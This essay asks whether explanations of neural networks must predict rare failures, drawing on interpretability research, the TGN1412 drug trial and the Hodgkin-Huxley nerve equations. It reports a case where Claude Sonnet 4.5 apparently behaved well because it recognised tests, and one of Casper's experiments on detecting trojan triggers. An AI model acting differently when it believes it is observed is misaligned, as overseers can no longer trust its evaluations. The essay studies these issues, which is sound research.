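# Whether explaining typical behaviour should require predicting rare failures

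## The adversarial standard and the case that it is too strict

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The network turns its input, such as a picture or a piece of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The results, called activations, go to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label for the picture or the next word of the text. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples.

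Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input, but people lack an account of the calculation that a person could follow. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how training gives the parts of a network roles that no programmer planned, and how systems that usually perform well can fail suddenly and badly. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network has learned. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts that carry out one task, and test their guesses by removing or replacing a part to see whether the behaviour changes (ablation). The resulting explanation is a simplified account of how the network produces its behaviour, which people can use to make predictions.

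One of the better-tested explanations is of a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe. Simple edge filters feed detectors of short lines, which feed detectors of curves. The researchers tested the curve detectors on ordinary photographs, then on artificial curves with different fills and colours, to rule out that they responded only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then rebuilt the circuit, setting the weights by hand according to the explanation, and the copy responded much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one the explanation would probably have failed if it were false.

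This chain of tests did not require anyone to find a picture on which InceptionV1 fails, so some researchers would say the work is unfinished. They hold explanations to an adversarial standard, under which people understand a network only when they can use their explanation to construct adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen or constructed to make a system fail. Others find this standard too strict.

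### Casper's case for hard tests

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT when Filan (2023) interviewed him, makes the fullest argument for testing explanations this way. In February 2023 he began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve blog posts in which he asks, among other things, why so much interpretability research had produced so few tools that practitioners use. He mostly blames the way explanations are evaluated. Researchers usually have no known correct answer to check an explanation against, so they look at their results, form a plausible interpretation, and publish it as a finding.

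Casper gives the example of a neuron (a single unit in a layer) that seems to detect dogs. If a researcher generates the image that activates the neuron most and it looks like a dog, then dog detection is a hypothesis about what the neuron does. If the neuron also responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs, the hypothesis has passed a weak test, since a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Casper becomes interested only when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs, including dogs in unusual kinds of picture, without affecting its performance on everything else.

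Casper accepts three kinds of evidence. Researchers may use an explanation to predict how the network will treat off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data or the data under study. This includes designing adversarial inputs. They may use the explanation to edit the network so that the behaviour changes as they intended. Or they may replace the network, or a part of it, with something simpler that does the same job. The adversarial standard is stricter than this list because it makes the first kind of evidence compulsory. The hand-built curve detectors would arguably satisfy Casper's list without anyone predicting a failure.

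Casper singles that item out because he thinks the dangerous failures that are hardest to find in highly capable and possibly deceptive systems will come from inputs that the available dataset lacks. Most interpretability tools show how a network handles particular examples or a particular dataset, so they offer little help with such inputs. To imitate the problem, Casper and colleagues ran a test with twelve trojans, which are hidden behaviours that particular triggers set off. Since a trigger can be anything, searching a dataset for mistakes may not reveal it. Nine methods generated images meant to expose the triggers, and people tried to pick the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, they chose correctly less than half the time on average.

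Casper worries most about failures that a substantial part of the network exists to produce, but whose triggering inputs are hard to come across in training. Sampling inputs would miss these failures, but a good account of the network's parts should include the mechanism behind them, and leaving it out would be a large omission. This argument is weaker when a failure has no mechanism of its own and occurs because an ordinary mechanism receives an input it cannot handle.

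### What a short explanation leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, raise a similar worry based on the size of networks. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit into roughly a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. Much of the model's size must therefore be needed for cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out those cases, and risks often arise in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

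This argument concerns whole models, so a single circuit could still have a short and accurate explanation, as the curve detectors seem to. The argument also doesn't establish that the cases an explanation leaves out are the dangerous ones, since a language model's long tail presumably includes many harmless facts, such as details about minor football clubs. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should put less into circuits and instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, but a summary of those patterns is also a compression and must leave things out. Still, they seem right to warn that an explanation can be very good in general and useless for the cases that matter most.

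### Average-case and worst-case error

The warning has a simple mathematical form. Let P(x) be the probability that input x turns up in ordinary use, f(x) the network's output, and E(x) the output that the explanation predicts. Let d be a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree. (Where outputs are probability distributions, as with a language model's guesses at the next word, researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) Then:

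average-case error = Σ P(x) · d(E(x), f(x)), summed over all inputs x

worst-case error = max d(E(x), f(x)), over all allowed inputs x

Suppose a system fails on one in a million inputs, and an explanation predicts that it always succeeds. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the explanation's average-case error is 0.000001, but its worst-case error is 1, the maximum. The explanation contains no information about the failures. A rival that correctly predicted half of them would reduce the average-case error by half a millionth, which few experiments could detect. Yet if people use the system ten million times a day, it fails about ten times a day.

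Random testing does not help much here. A hundred thousand random tests would miss the failure about nine times in ten, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to overcome this limit with methods that use a network's weights and a description of its inputs to estimate how often a catastrophic output would occur, even if nobody has ever seen one. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For one simple type of network, ARC has an estimator that beats random sampling on average over settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of that problem.

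Both the average and the worst case depend on which inputs someone chooses to include. An input that never occurs in ordinary use doesn't affect the average, however badly the explanation does on it. If the set of allowed inputs is broad enough, nearly any explanation will do terribly in the worst case.

In the one-in-a-million example, the network fails at its task on the same inputs on which the explanation fails to match the network. These failures do not have to occur together, because an explanation can correctly predict a network's mistake. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, classifies a picture of an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to foresee this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to images and to text,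 and an explanation that includes those neurons predicts the mistake.

Conversely, a network may answer correctly where the explanation predicts an error, or by a different route from the one the explanation describes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. Two pupils can give the same answers to every multiplication question on a test, one from a memorised table and the other by long multiplication. Someone who thought both were reciting the table would predict all their answers but be wrong about how one pupil reached them.

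The adversarial standard requires failures of the network as evidence about the explanation. Taken literally, it has the odd consequence that nobody could ever understand a network that makes no mistakes. Its defenders would presumably accept a proof of correctness instead, but that is much harder to supply.

### What other sciences ask for

Nobody seems to have published the full case that the adversarial standard is too strict. It consists of two arguments, and a reader could accept either without the other. The first is that scientists in other fields do not require this much of their explanations. The second is that an explanation is not wrong just because it does not cover unusual inputs.

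Kästner and Crook propose that researchers should investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms, by breaking a capacity down into sub-functions, locating each in some part of the system and then interfering with the parts. They also hold that an explanation need not describe individual weights to be useful, and that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far an explanation must enable prediction; Michael Scriven and Carl Hempel argued about this using a medical example.

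Kästner and Crook, however, recommend the biological approach because they expect it to help people anticipate what a system will do with novel inputs, so they are not using the comparison to argue for a weaker standard. Their example of the benefit is CLIP's response to written labels. Hendrycks and Hiscott also draw on meteorology, biology and psychology, but they infer that the search for mechanisms inside networks is largely a mistake, because scientists who study complex systems usually work at a higher level. Since the two papers start from much the same comparison and disagree about whether there should be more or less of this research, the comparison alone is weak support for either position.

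Leniency is also harder to justify for networks than for biology. Biologists forgive some gaps in one another's explanations because nobody could have done better. A physiologist cannot map every connection in a human brain, repeat an experiment exactly, or change one cell and leave all the others untouched, whereas a network researcher can do the equivalent of each. Network researchers still have some excuse, because a network usually has far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, even with complete access to its weights.

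### When silence is not error

The argument from silence is stronger, in part because it can be based on an existing definition. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is explanatorily faithful *over some data distribution* to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies closely match the network's own on inputs from that distribution. The network's behaviour on other inputs does not affect whether the explanation is faithful over that distribution. They do not conclude that adversarial tests are unfair, and they insist that explanations must be falsifiable, so that some possible observation could show them to be wrong. But their definition allows for an explanation that is correct about ordinary inputs and does not cover strange ones.

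James Woodward, a philosopher of science, gave an influential general form of this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argued that a generalisation can explain something if it would still hold under some range of interventions (deliberate changes to the things it relates), even if not under all of them. For example, under Hooke's law, a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. The law is true of gentle stretching even though it fails once the spring is stretched so far that the metal deforms.

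With a network, the interventions are changes to the input or to the internal activations. An explanation's scope is the range over which its author claims it holds. A wrong prediction within that scope shows that the explanation is wrong, while surprising behaviour outside it shows only that the explanation is limited.

This defence works only for researchers who state the scope beforehand. Otherwise they can answer every counterexample by saying that the explanation never applied there, so no observation could count against it. The defence also assumes that ordinary and unusual inputs use different parts of the computation, and there is evidence that in image classifiers they often do not. A tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels of a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Casper discusses an experiment in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues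 made such changes to a set of training images, pushing each image towards some other class and then relabelling it as that class. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, but networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on unaltered ones.

So the invisible changes contained patterns that help with ordinary classification. If a network always relies on such patterns, an explanation of how it recognises pandas that omits them is incomplete even for ordinary photographs, and the failure only reveals the omission. But Preetum Nakkiran later constructed alterations that fool one network and rarely fool others trained in the same way, which suggests that some adversarial inputs exploit quirks of individual networks. Casper thinks the truth lies between these two explanations but closer to useful patterns, at least in vision.

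How much an explanation can leave out also depends on what people want it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish someone who wants to make crude interventions, someone who is curious about the science and someone who needs guarantees about performance, and they expect each to need a different level of precision. They add that how to measure precision also depends on the purpose. An average over typical inputs may be enough for someone who is curious, but not for someone who has to guarantee that something never happens.

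### The pragmatic and the ambitious

Late in 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed publicly about how much understanding to aim for. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had dropped complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team's manifesto, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, opens with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. In the team's view, a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough to do this.

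The intervention suggests that people can do useful things with a network they do not understand. It does not show that the adversarial standard is too strict, because being useful does not make a partial account an understanding of the network. Casper would probably also count the intervention as good evidence, because it is an edit that works as intended. Google DeepMind lists handcrafted adversarial examples as one of several ways to check whether researchers have understood something.

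Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the older goal of understanding networks fully. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. Gao wants to use the most severe tests eventually, but reports that the strictest measures researchers can devise now give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so they have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. This is probably the best practical reason for not starting with the adversarial standard, because a test that everything fails cannot show which of two explanations is better. It justifies using easier tests as well, but it does not justify calling an explanation complete when it has passed only those.

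### Five demands

Much of the disagreement comes from treating strictness as a yes-or-no question. We can make at least five demands of an explanation, ranging from mild to severe, and CLIP's trouble with labels can illustrate all of them.

1. Predict ordinary unseen inputs. The explanation should give the right answer about how CLIP will classify a new photograph of an apple.
2. State the scope. Its author should say where it applies, for instance to photographs that contain no writing.
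3. Name a kind of input that causes failure. Here that means predicting that written labels will mislead CLIP.
4. Construct such an input. Someone uses the explanation to produce a particular picture, such as the apple with "phone" stuck to it, and CLIP gets it wrong.
5. Guarantee that no other failures exist. Someone shows that, within a stated set of pictures, nothing besides writing will mislead CLIP.

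The adversarial standard requires constructing an input that makes the system fail. Doing so counts in favour of an explanation only if the explanation helped to construct the input, because attackers can often find failures by automatic search without understanding the system. Kästner and Crook's hopes for novel inputs come closest to the demand for the kind of failure, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition requires a match on a stated distribution, which covers prediction and scope. ARC's estimates fit none of the five demands neatly, since a researcher could learn how often a system fails without learning which inputs make it fail.

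Guaranteeing that there are no other failures is a far larger step than the rest. One reader who replied to Gao argued that even a perfect answer to a single question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, and thought no person could do this. Tests that search for the worst case can come closer to a guarantee than random tests do, though they may still miss failures. Adversarial ablation, for example, replaces supposedly unimportant parts of a network so as to change its output as much as possible.

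## Medicine: late-stage syphilis and the TGN1412 drug trial

Philosophers of science debated whether explanations must predict long before anyone tried to explain a trained network. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer dipped into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Then the mercury warms too, and expands much more than the glass did. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion and how a thermometer is built could have predicted this. Hempel and Oppenheim thought that any scientific explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event.

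Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that many everyday explanations could not have served as predictions. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel and Oppenheim called such explanations incomplete, but said they may still show researchers where to look for the rest.

Their thesis differs from the adversarial standard because it requires predicting only the event that someone claims to explain. An account of how a machine works on ordinary days would not have to predict its breakdowns. However, they also require the laws in an explanation to be true, so one breakdown would refute an account that includes a law that the machine always works.

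### Syphilis and paresis

Michael Scriven attacked the thesis in the journal *Science* in 1959. His counterexample was paresis, a brain disease that can develop many years after an untreated syphilis infection and leads to dementia and paralysis. Syphilis is the only cause of paresis, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the earlier infection. But only a small percentage of people with syphilis develop paresis. A doctor who had examined the same patient years before and knew about the infection should therefore have predicted that paresis would not occur, even though this prediction would be wrong for the few patients who needed a warning.

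Scriven's article was mainly about evolutionary biology, where he also thought that scientists could explain events they could not have predicted. Biologists can explain why a species died out even if its fate depended on changes in its surroundings that nobody could have foreseen. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued similarly in 1961 that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict the appearance of a new species, although many competent scientists thought the theory explained a great deal.

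Hempel replied in 1965 that syphilis alone does not adequately explain paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's winning first prize by saying that he had bought one. Hempel held that a good explanation of an event must give grounds for expecting it with at least reasonable probability. He applied the same standard to evolution. In his view, saying that dinosaars appeared and later died out describes the extinction without explaining it. To explain it, biologists would need many further hypotheses about the climate, the terrain and competing species. If they had enough of these to explain the extinction, they could also say that it had been likely.

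Scriven gave another kind of case, which matters more for anyone who studies failures. Engineers may conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge because they found signs of fatigue and ruled out an excessive load and external damage. But only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough. Hempel answered that his thesis was conditional, meaning that the engineers could have predicted the collapse if they had known how severe the fatigue was. This seems right, but nobody can go back and check with a bridge. A researcher who explains a network's mistake after seeing it can test the explanation by using it to predict what the network will do with a new input of the same kind.

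Hempel and Scriven were both partly right about paresis, because "why did this patient develop it?" can mean two things. The infection explains why this patient developed paresis and a neighbour who never had syphilis did not, but it doesn't explain why another untreated patient stayed well, since both had the infection.

The paresis example therefore gives some support to people who find the adversarial standard too strict. An explanation can be true and very useful even if it doesn't identify which cases will go wrong. Doctors can prevent paresis by treating everyone who has syphilis, without knowing which patients would have developed it.

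The syphilis example does not support an explanation that leaves out failures. Scriven's account is about a failure, and it identifies the group of people in which every case will occur. That goes much of the way towards naming a kind of input that causes failure, which is one of the stricter of the five demands. An explanation that covers only a network's ordinary behaviour is like an account of the healthy brain that never mentions syphilis, and Scriven did not argue that such an account explains paresis. Doctors also have the same reason as biologists for stopping where they do, since nobody can record every difference between two patients.

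### A drug that monkeys tolerated

Scriven's doctor reasons back from a disease to its cause, but drug developers have to use an account of how a drug works to predict its effects on people who have never taken it. In March 2006 such a prediction failed badly at Northwick Park Hospital in London.

TeGenero's drug TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target. The company hoped to use it against inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and possibly against a type of leukaemia. It binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are white blood cells that attack infections and direct other immune cells. Normally a T cell becomes active when another of its receptors recognises one particular molecule, and a signal through CD28 adds to the effect. TGN1412 could activate T cells through CD28 with hardly any help from the other receptor, so it acted on whole populations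 of T cells at once.

TeGenero was relying on regulatory T cells, a minority that restrain the others, to treat diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. The immunologist Peter Lachmann sets out the proposed mechanism in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The antibody stimulates all the T cells that carry CD28, and the ordinary ones release a signalling protein called interleukin-2. Regulatory T cells have a receptor for this protein, and interleukin-2 combined with the signal through CD28 makes them multiply until they can control the ordinary T cells. *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of drug development, describes much the same sequence in animals, with general activation first and regulatory T cells then rapidly counteracting it.

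Rodent studies had provided the evidence that regulatory T cells would benefit most. TGN1412 binds only weakly to rodent CD28, according to the review *TGN1412*, and researchers had treated rats with a related antibody instead. They tested the drug itself in monkeys, whose CD28 it binds strongly. Cynomolgus monkeys showed no signs of illness at any dose up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Their blood levels of two cytokines (signalling proteins of the immune system) rose by about 9 times at 5 milligrams per kilogram and about 18 times at 50. But two others that drive inflammation, TNF-alpha and interferon-gamma, did not rise, and the investigators did not think the changes very important. They chose a starting dose for people of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the largest dose the monkeys had tolerated.

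Eight healthy men took part on 13 March, six receiving TGN1412 and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who took over the men's care, describe what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Within about an hour and a half, all six men given the drug were ill, with headaches, back pain and nausea. Their median level of TNF-alpha rose from about 3 picograms per millilitre of blood to 1,760 in the first hour, and to nearly 4,700 by the fourth. Interferon-gamma rose from 7 to at least 5,000 in four hours. Levels of both cytokines had stayed flat in the monkeys.

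The animals had also shown a temporary increase in lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells. In the men, the median count fell by about 97% within eight hours, so the animal results failed to predict even the direction of the change.

Such a runaway release is called a cytokine storm. Within 16 hours all six men were in intensive care with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. Two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. All six survived. Regulators tested the drug from the same batch and found no contamination or manufacturing error.

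### Why the monkeys stayed well

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (2008) found that TGN1412 attached to human and monkey T cells about equally well, but the monkey cells did not show the calcium signal that marks the start of activation. The part of CD28 outside the cell was also identical in humans and in the 14 rhesus and 11 cynomolgus monkeys sequenced. A better fit to human CD28 was therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

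Researchers at NIBSC, the British institute for biological standards, helped to find the difference, which was in effector memory T cells. These cells have met their target before and can respond to it quickly. In people, the helper cells of this type carry CD28, and they released interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma when TGN1412 activated them in the laboratory. In the animal species that developers had used for safety tests, the same cells lack CD28, so the drug could not act on them. The 2010 study that reported this difference described it as almost certainly responsible for the failure of the animal tests. Baboons, which TeGenero had not used, do have CD28 on these cells.

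This is probably only part of the mechanism. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, points out that activation also required the antibody's stem to bind receptors on other cells, and that people seem to have underestimated this. This requirement may help explain why laboratory tests on human blood cells had also missed the danger. In late 2006 NIBSC found that the antibody strongly activated cells in a dish only when something held it in place. Other researchers later got strong reactions by first keeping the blood cells packed together, as they are in tissue.

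### False, or outside its scope?

The trial contradicted only part of TeGenero's explanation. The drug bound to CD28 in people and activated their T cells. A government-appointed expert group found no evidence that anything except the antibody's action on its intended target had caused the reaction, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. TeGenero's account of what happens in rodents may also be correct. But the company was wrong to claim that regulatory T cells would restrain the other T cells in healthy people at the starting dose.

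TeGenero was developing a drug for people and relied on its account to justify giving it to them. Nobody would have started a human trial based only on a claim about rats and monkeys. So even if the account was correct about animals, it was wrong and not merely limited, because the company had included people in its scope.

The argument from the monkeys had a further fault, which testing more monkeys would not have exposed. The monkeys stayed well because a crucial group of their immune cells could not react to the drug as human cells can, so their health did not show that the drug was safe for people. Researchers could have kept predicting correctly that the next monkey would be fine without learning how a person would respond.

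The evidence suggests that no one could have known the scope beforehand. In a statement quoted in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*, the British medicines regulator blamed an unpredicted biological action in humans and called the earlier testing "apparently adequate". NIBSC later concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted the reaction to this drug. The binding tests were also misleading, because a drug that attaches equally well to the cells of two species seems likely to affect both species equally.

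But there had been warnings. In November 2005 Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had written that most drugs of this type are so selective for their human target that they may have little effect on the animals in safety tests. An older antibody that also activates T cells, OKT3, had caused cytokine storms in patients. Because of OKT3, TeGenero mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm in its brochure for investigators and called for appropriate counter-measures, but did not describe them. An immunologist writing on the company's headed paper told the ethics committee that the risk was low but that nobody could completely exclude it.

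Lachmann adds that the proposed mechanism should perhaps have made people cautious, because it depends on a balance. The ordinary T cells have to release enough interleukin-2 to stimulate the regulatory ones but not enough to do harm, and there have to be enough regulatory cells to take control. This balance could easily differ between species, or between people of different ages and states of health. Someone who had asked how the explanation could fail might have found this weakness without knowing anything about effector memory cells.

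So it seems nobody could have said where the boundary lay, but people could have known that they had no good evidence that humans fell within it. The case is also a problem for the view that naming a kind of failure is enough. The developers had named the right kind, but they misjudged how likely it was because they relied on animals that could not show it.

### Harms that no mechanism predicts

Day (2006) reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* that the expert group made 22 recommendations about how to test new drugs, and the Royal Statistical Society made its own. Several of them limit the damage when an explanation turns out to be wrong. The official response did not demand a complete theory of T cells before the next trial.

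The simplest precaution is to wait between volunteers. At Northwick Park the staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, and all six men had received the drug an hour after the first infusion began. The severe headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. If the staff had treated one man and watched him until the next day, they would probably have harmed one person instead of six. They could have done this without understanding CD28 any better.

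Another precaution is to start below the smallest dose that researchers expect to have any biological effect in people, which they can estimate partly from human cells. A common method had been to give people a small fraction of the largest dose that causes no harm in animals. This works only if the drug does roughly the same thing in animals and people. When the animals lack the cells that cause the harm, the dose they tolerate doesn't show what is safe for people, even after it is divided by 500. *Safety of biologics, lessons learnt from TGN1412* (2009) reports that the volunteers received close to the dose that stimulates the immune system most.

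These precautions suit a harm that strikes quickly and affects nearly everyone, but they do much less about one that affects one patient in several thousand. For rare harms, medicine relies on counting cases, and a short calculation shows how little it proves to have seen none.

Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. Let p be the true probability of liver failure for each patient. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians can set this probability to 5%:

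(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000

The 1 in 1,000 figure is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that anyone believes the rate is that high. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound for n patients is roughly 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three.

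If the rate were 1 in 1,000, a million users would suffer about a thousand cases of liver failure. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the developers would need about 30,000 patients with no cases. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients will have no cases about three times in four, even though a million users would suffer about a hundred. If a case does occur in the trial, the investigators may not attribute it to the drug, because liver failure also has other causes.

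The approximation is poor for very small groups, so the exact formula is better there. If all six men at Northwick Park had stayed well, the exact upper bound on the rate of harm would still have been 39%.

The rule also assumes that the people in the count resemble those who will take the drug later. If a million monkeys had taken the drug and stayed healthy, the rule would have bounded the risk at 3 in a million for monkeys but not for people. A similar problem arose in the first days after the trial, when experts assured the public that serious harm in first human trials was very rare. Most of the record behind this assurance came from chemical drugs. When the regulator reviewed its approvals since May 2004, it found 40 first human trials of antibodies like TGN1412. Even if 40 such trials had passed without a disaster, the rule would still allow a rate of up to about one disaster in 14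 trials.

This is why surveillance continues after a regulator approves a drug. An approved drug reaches far more patients than any trial can recruit, including groups that trials often leave out, such as pregnant women, very frail people and people who take several other medicines. Most trials also end too soon to catch a harm that takes years to develop. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and researchers look for patterns in the reports and in large collections of medical records. The reports alone are weak evidence, because they seldom show how many people took the drug without trouble or how many would have fallen ill anyway. But they can prompt a proper study, and the regulator can then add a warning, restrict the drug or withdraw it.

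Drug regulators are thus fairly lenient about explanations. They approve drugs even when nobody can use the mechanism to predict every rare harm. But they do not treat the lack of a predicted harm as evidence of safety, and they keep checking at considerable expense. Their leniency offers limited support for relying on a partial explanation of a network, because it comes with trials, monitoring and a way to withdraw the product.

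The Royal Statistical Society proposed that regulators collect the results of first human trials and record how often three kinds of harm occurred: those the developers had predicted, those they had considered possible but unlikely, and those nobody had thought of. Over time, these records would show how far to trust a developer who calls a risk low. TeGenero's cytokine storm would belong to the second kind, since the developers had foreseen it but thought it unlikely, and it occurred in every volunteer who received the drug.

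## Neuroscience: the equations of the nerve impulse and a microprocessor studied like a brain

Physiologists who studied the nerve impulse had an easier task than drug developers, who had to guess from monkeys how people would respond. The physiologists could take a single fibre out of a squid, set its voltage and measure the current. Their explanation is probably the most admired in neuroscience, so it is a good test of the claim that neuroscientists do not expect explanations to predict failures.

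A nerve cell sends signals along a fibre called an axon. The axon has more sodium outside and more potassium inside, and at rest the inside is about 60 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, or action potential, the voltage across a stretch of membrane rises by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a few milliseconds, and this change travels along the fibre. The squid has an axon almost half a millimetre wide, which is wide enough for researchers to push an electrode down the inside.

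### Holding the voltage still

The impulse is hard to analyse as it happens, because the voltage affects how easily sodium and potassium cross the membrane, and their movement changes the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley prevented this feedback with the voltage clamp. *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains that the clamp changes the voltage across the membrane suddenly and then holds it constant. A circuit holds it there by supplying a current that cancels the flow through the membrane, so the supplied current shows how large that flow is. They also replaced sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which let them work out how much of the current sodium carried.

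They began these experiments in Plymouth in 1947, according to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*. They found that when the inside of the axon becomes less negative, the membrane's conductance for sodium (how readily it lets sodium through) rises quickly and then falls by itself, while its conductance for potassium rises more slowly and stays high.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put these results into equations. They described potassium with a number n between 0 and 1, which changes over time as follows:

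dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage at that moment. One can picture n as the share of charged particles in position to let potassium through. Particles move into position at rate α and out of it at rate β. The potassium conductance is its maximum multiplied by n⁴, as if four particles had to be in position at once. In one axon, n was about 0.32 at rest, so the conductance was 1% of its maximum. When the clamp raised the voltage by 26 millivolts, n rose to 0.73 and the conductance to 28%.

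Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because the potassium conductance, like n⁴, starts to rise only after a delay but falls without one. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the added complication.

Sodium needs two such numbers, because its conductance rises and then falls while the voltage stays the same. The number m rises quickly and opens the way for sodium, while h falls more slowly and closes it. The sodium conductance is its maximum multiplied by m³h. In modern notation, the whole model of a patch of membrane is:

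C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

V is the voltage inside the axon relative to the outside, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter supplies. gNa and gK are the maximum conductances for sodium and potassium, and gL is the small, constant conductance for the leak of other ions. Each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop.

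An impulse begins when a stimulus raises V a little, and m rises within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in and raises V further, which raises m further, and the voltage shoots up. Meanwhile h falls and n rises. The sodium current dies away, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back to rest or slightly below. For a few milliseconds n remains high and h low, so a second stimulus has little effect.

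### Predicting an impulse from clamped voltages

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations only to recordings made while they held the voltage constant. When they then let the voltage in the equations vary freely, the calculated impulse closely resembled a real one in height, shape and duration.

They also calculated how fast an impulse travels. They had to guess a speed and solve the equations with it. If the guess was too low, the calculated voltage grew without limit in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. Only the right speed brought the voltage back to rest. For a fibre whose thickness and electrical resistance they had measured, the calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in that fibre was 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

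The equations also gave a threshold of about 6 millivolts for setting off an impulse, compared with about 8 in the axon. They reproduced the short period after an impulse when an axon cannot fire again, and anode break excitation, in which an axon fires after the end of a current that made its inside more negative. Hodgkin and Huxley made no adjustments to fit any of these results. They wrote that in most cases nobody could have predicted how changing one equation would affect the final solution.

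*Control of organ size*, a commentary on theory in biology, calls this the gold standard for mathematical models because the equations predicted the impulse with no free parameters. The model had many fitted parameters, but experiments of a different kind had set all their values before the prediction was made.

Predicting the impulse from clamp measurements is a harder test than predicting ordinary unseen inputs, the mildest of the five demands. A researcher who fits an explanation of a network to some photographs and tests it on others is using the same kind of data for both. The voltage changes continuously during an impulse, whereas a clamp holds it constant. So neuroscience's best-known success supports the view that an explanation can be good without predicting failures, but it doesn't show that weak tests are enough.

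### Gaps and errors

Hodgkin and Huxley also said that their equations, in their existing form, applied only to short-term responses of the squid's giant axon after its removal from the animal. Other tissues would need different numbers at least. Sodium leaks into the axon and potassium leaks out, and the equations include nothing that pumps them back, so an axon that obeyed the equations would gradually run down. This happens to an isolated axon but not to one in a living squid.

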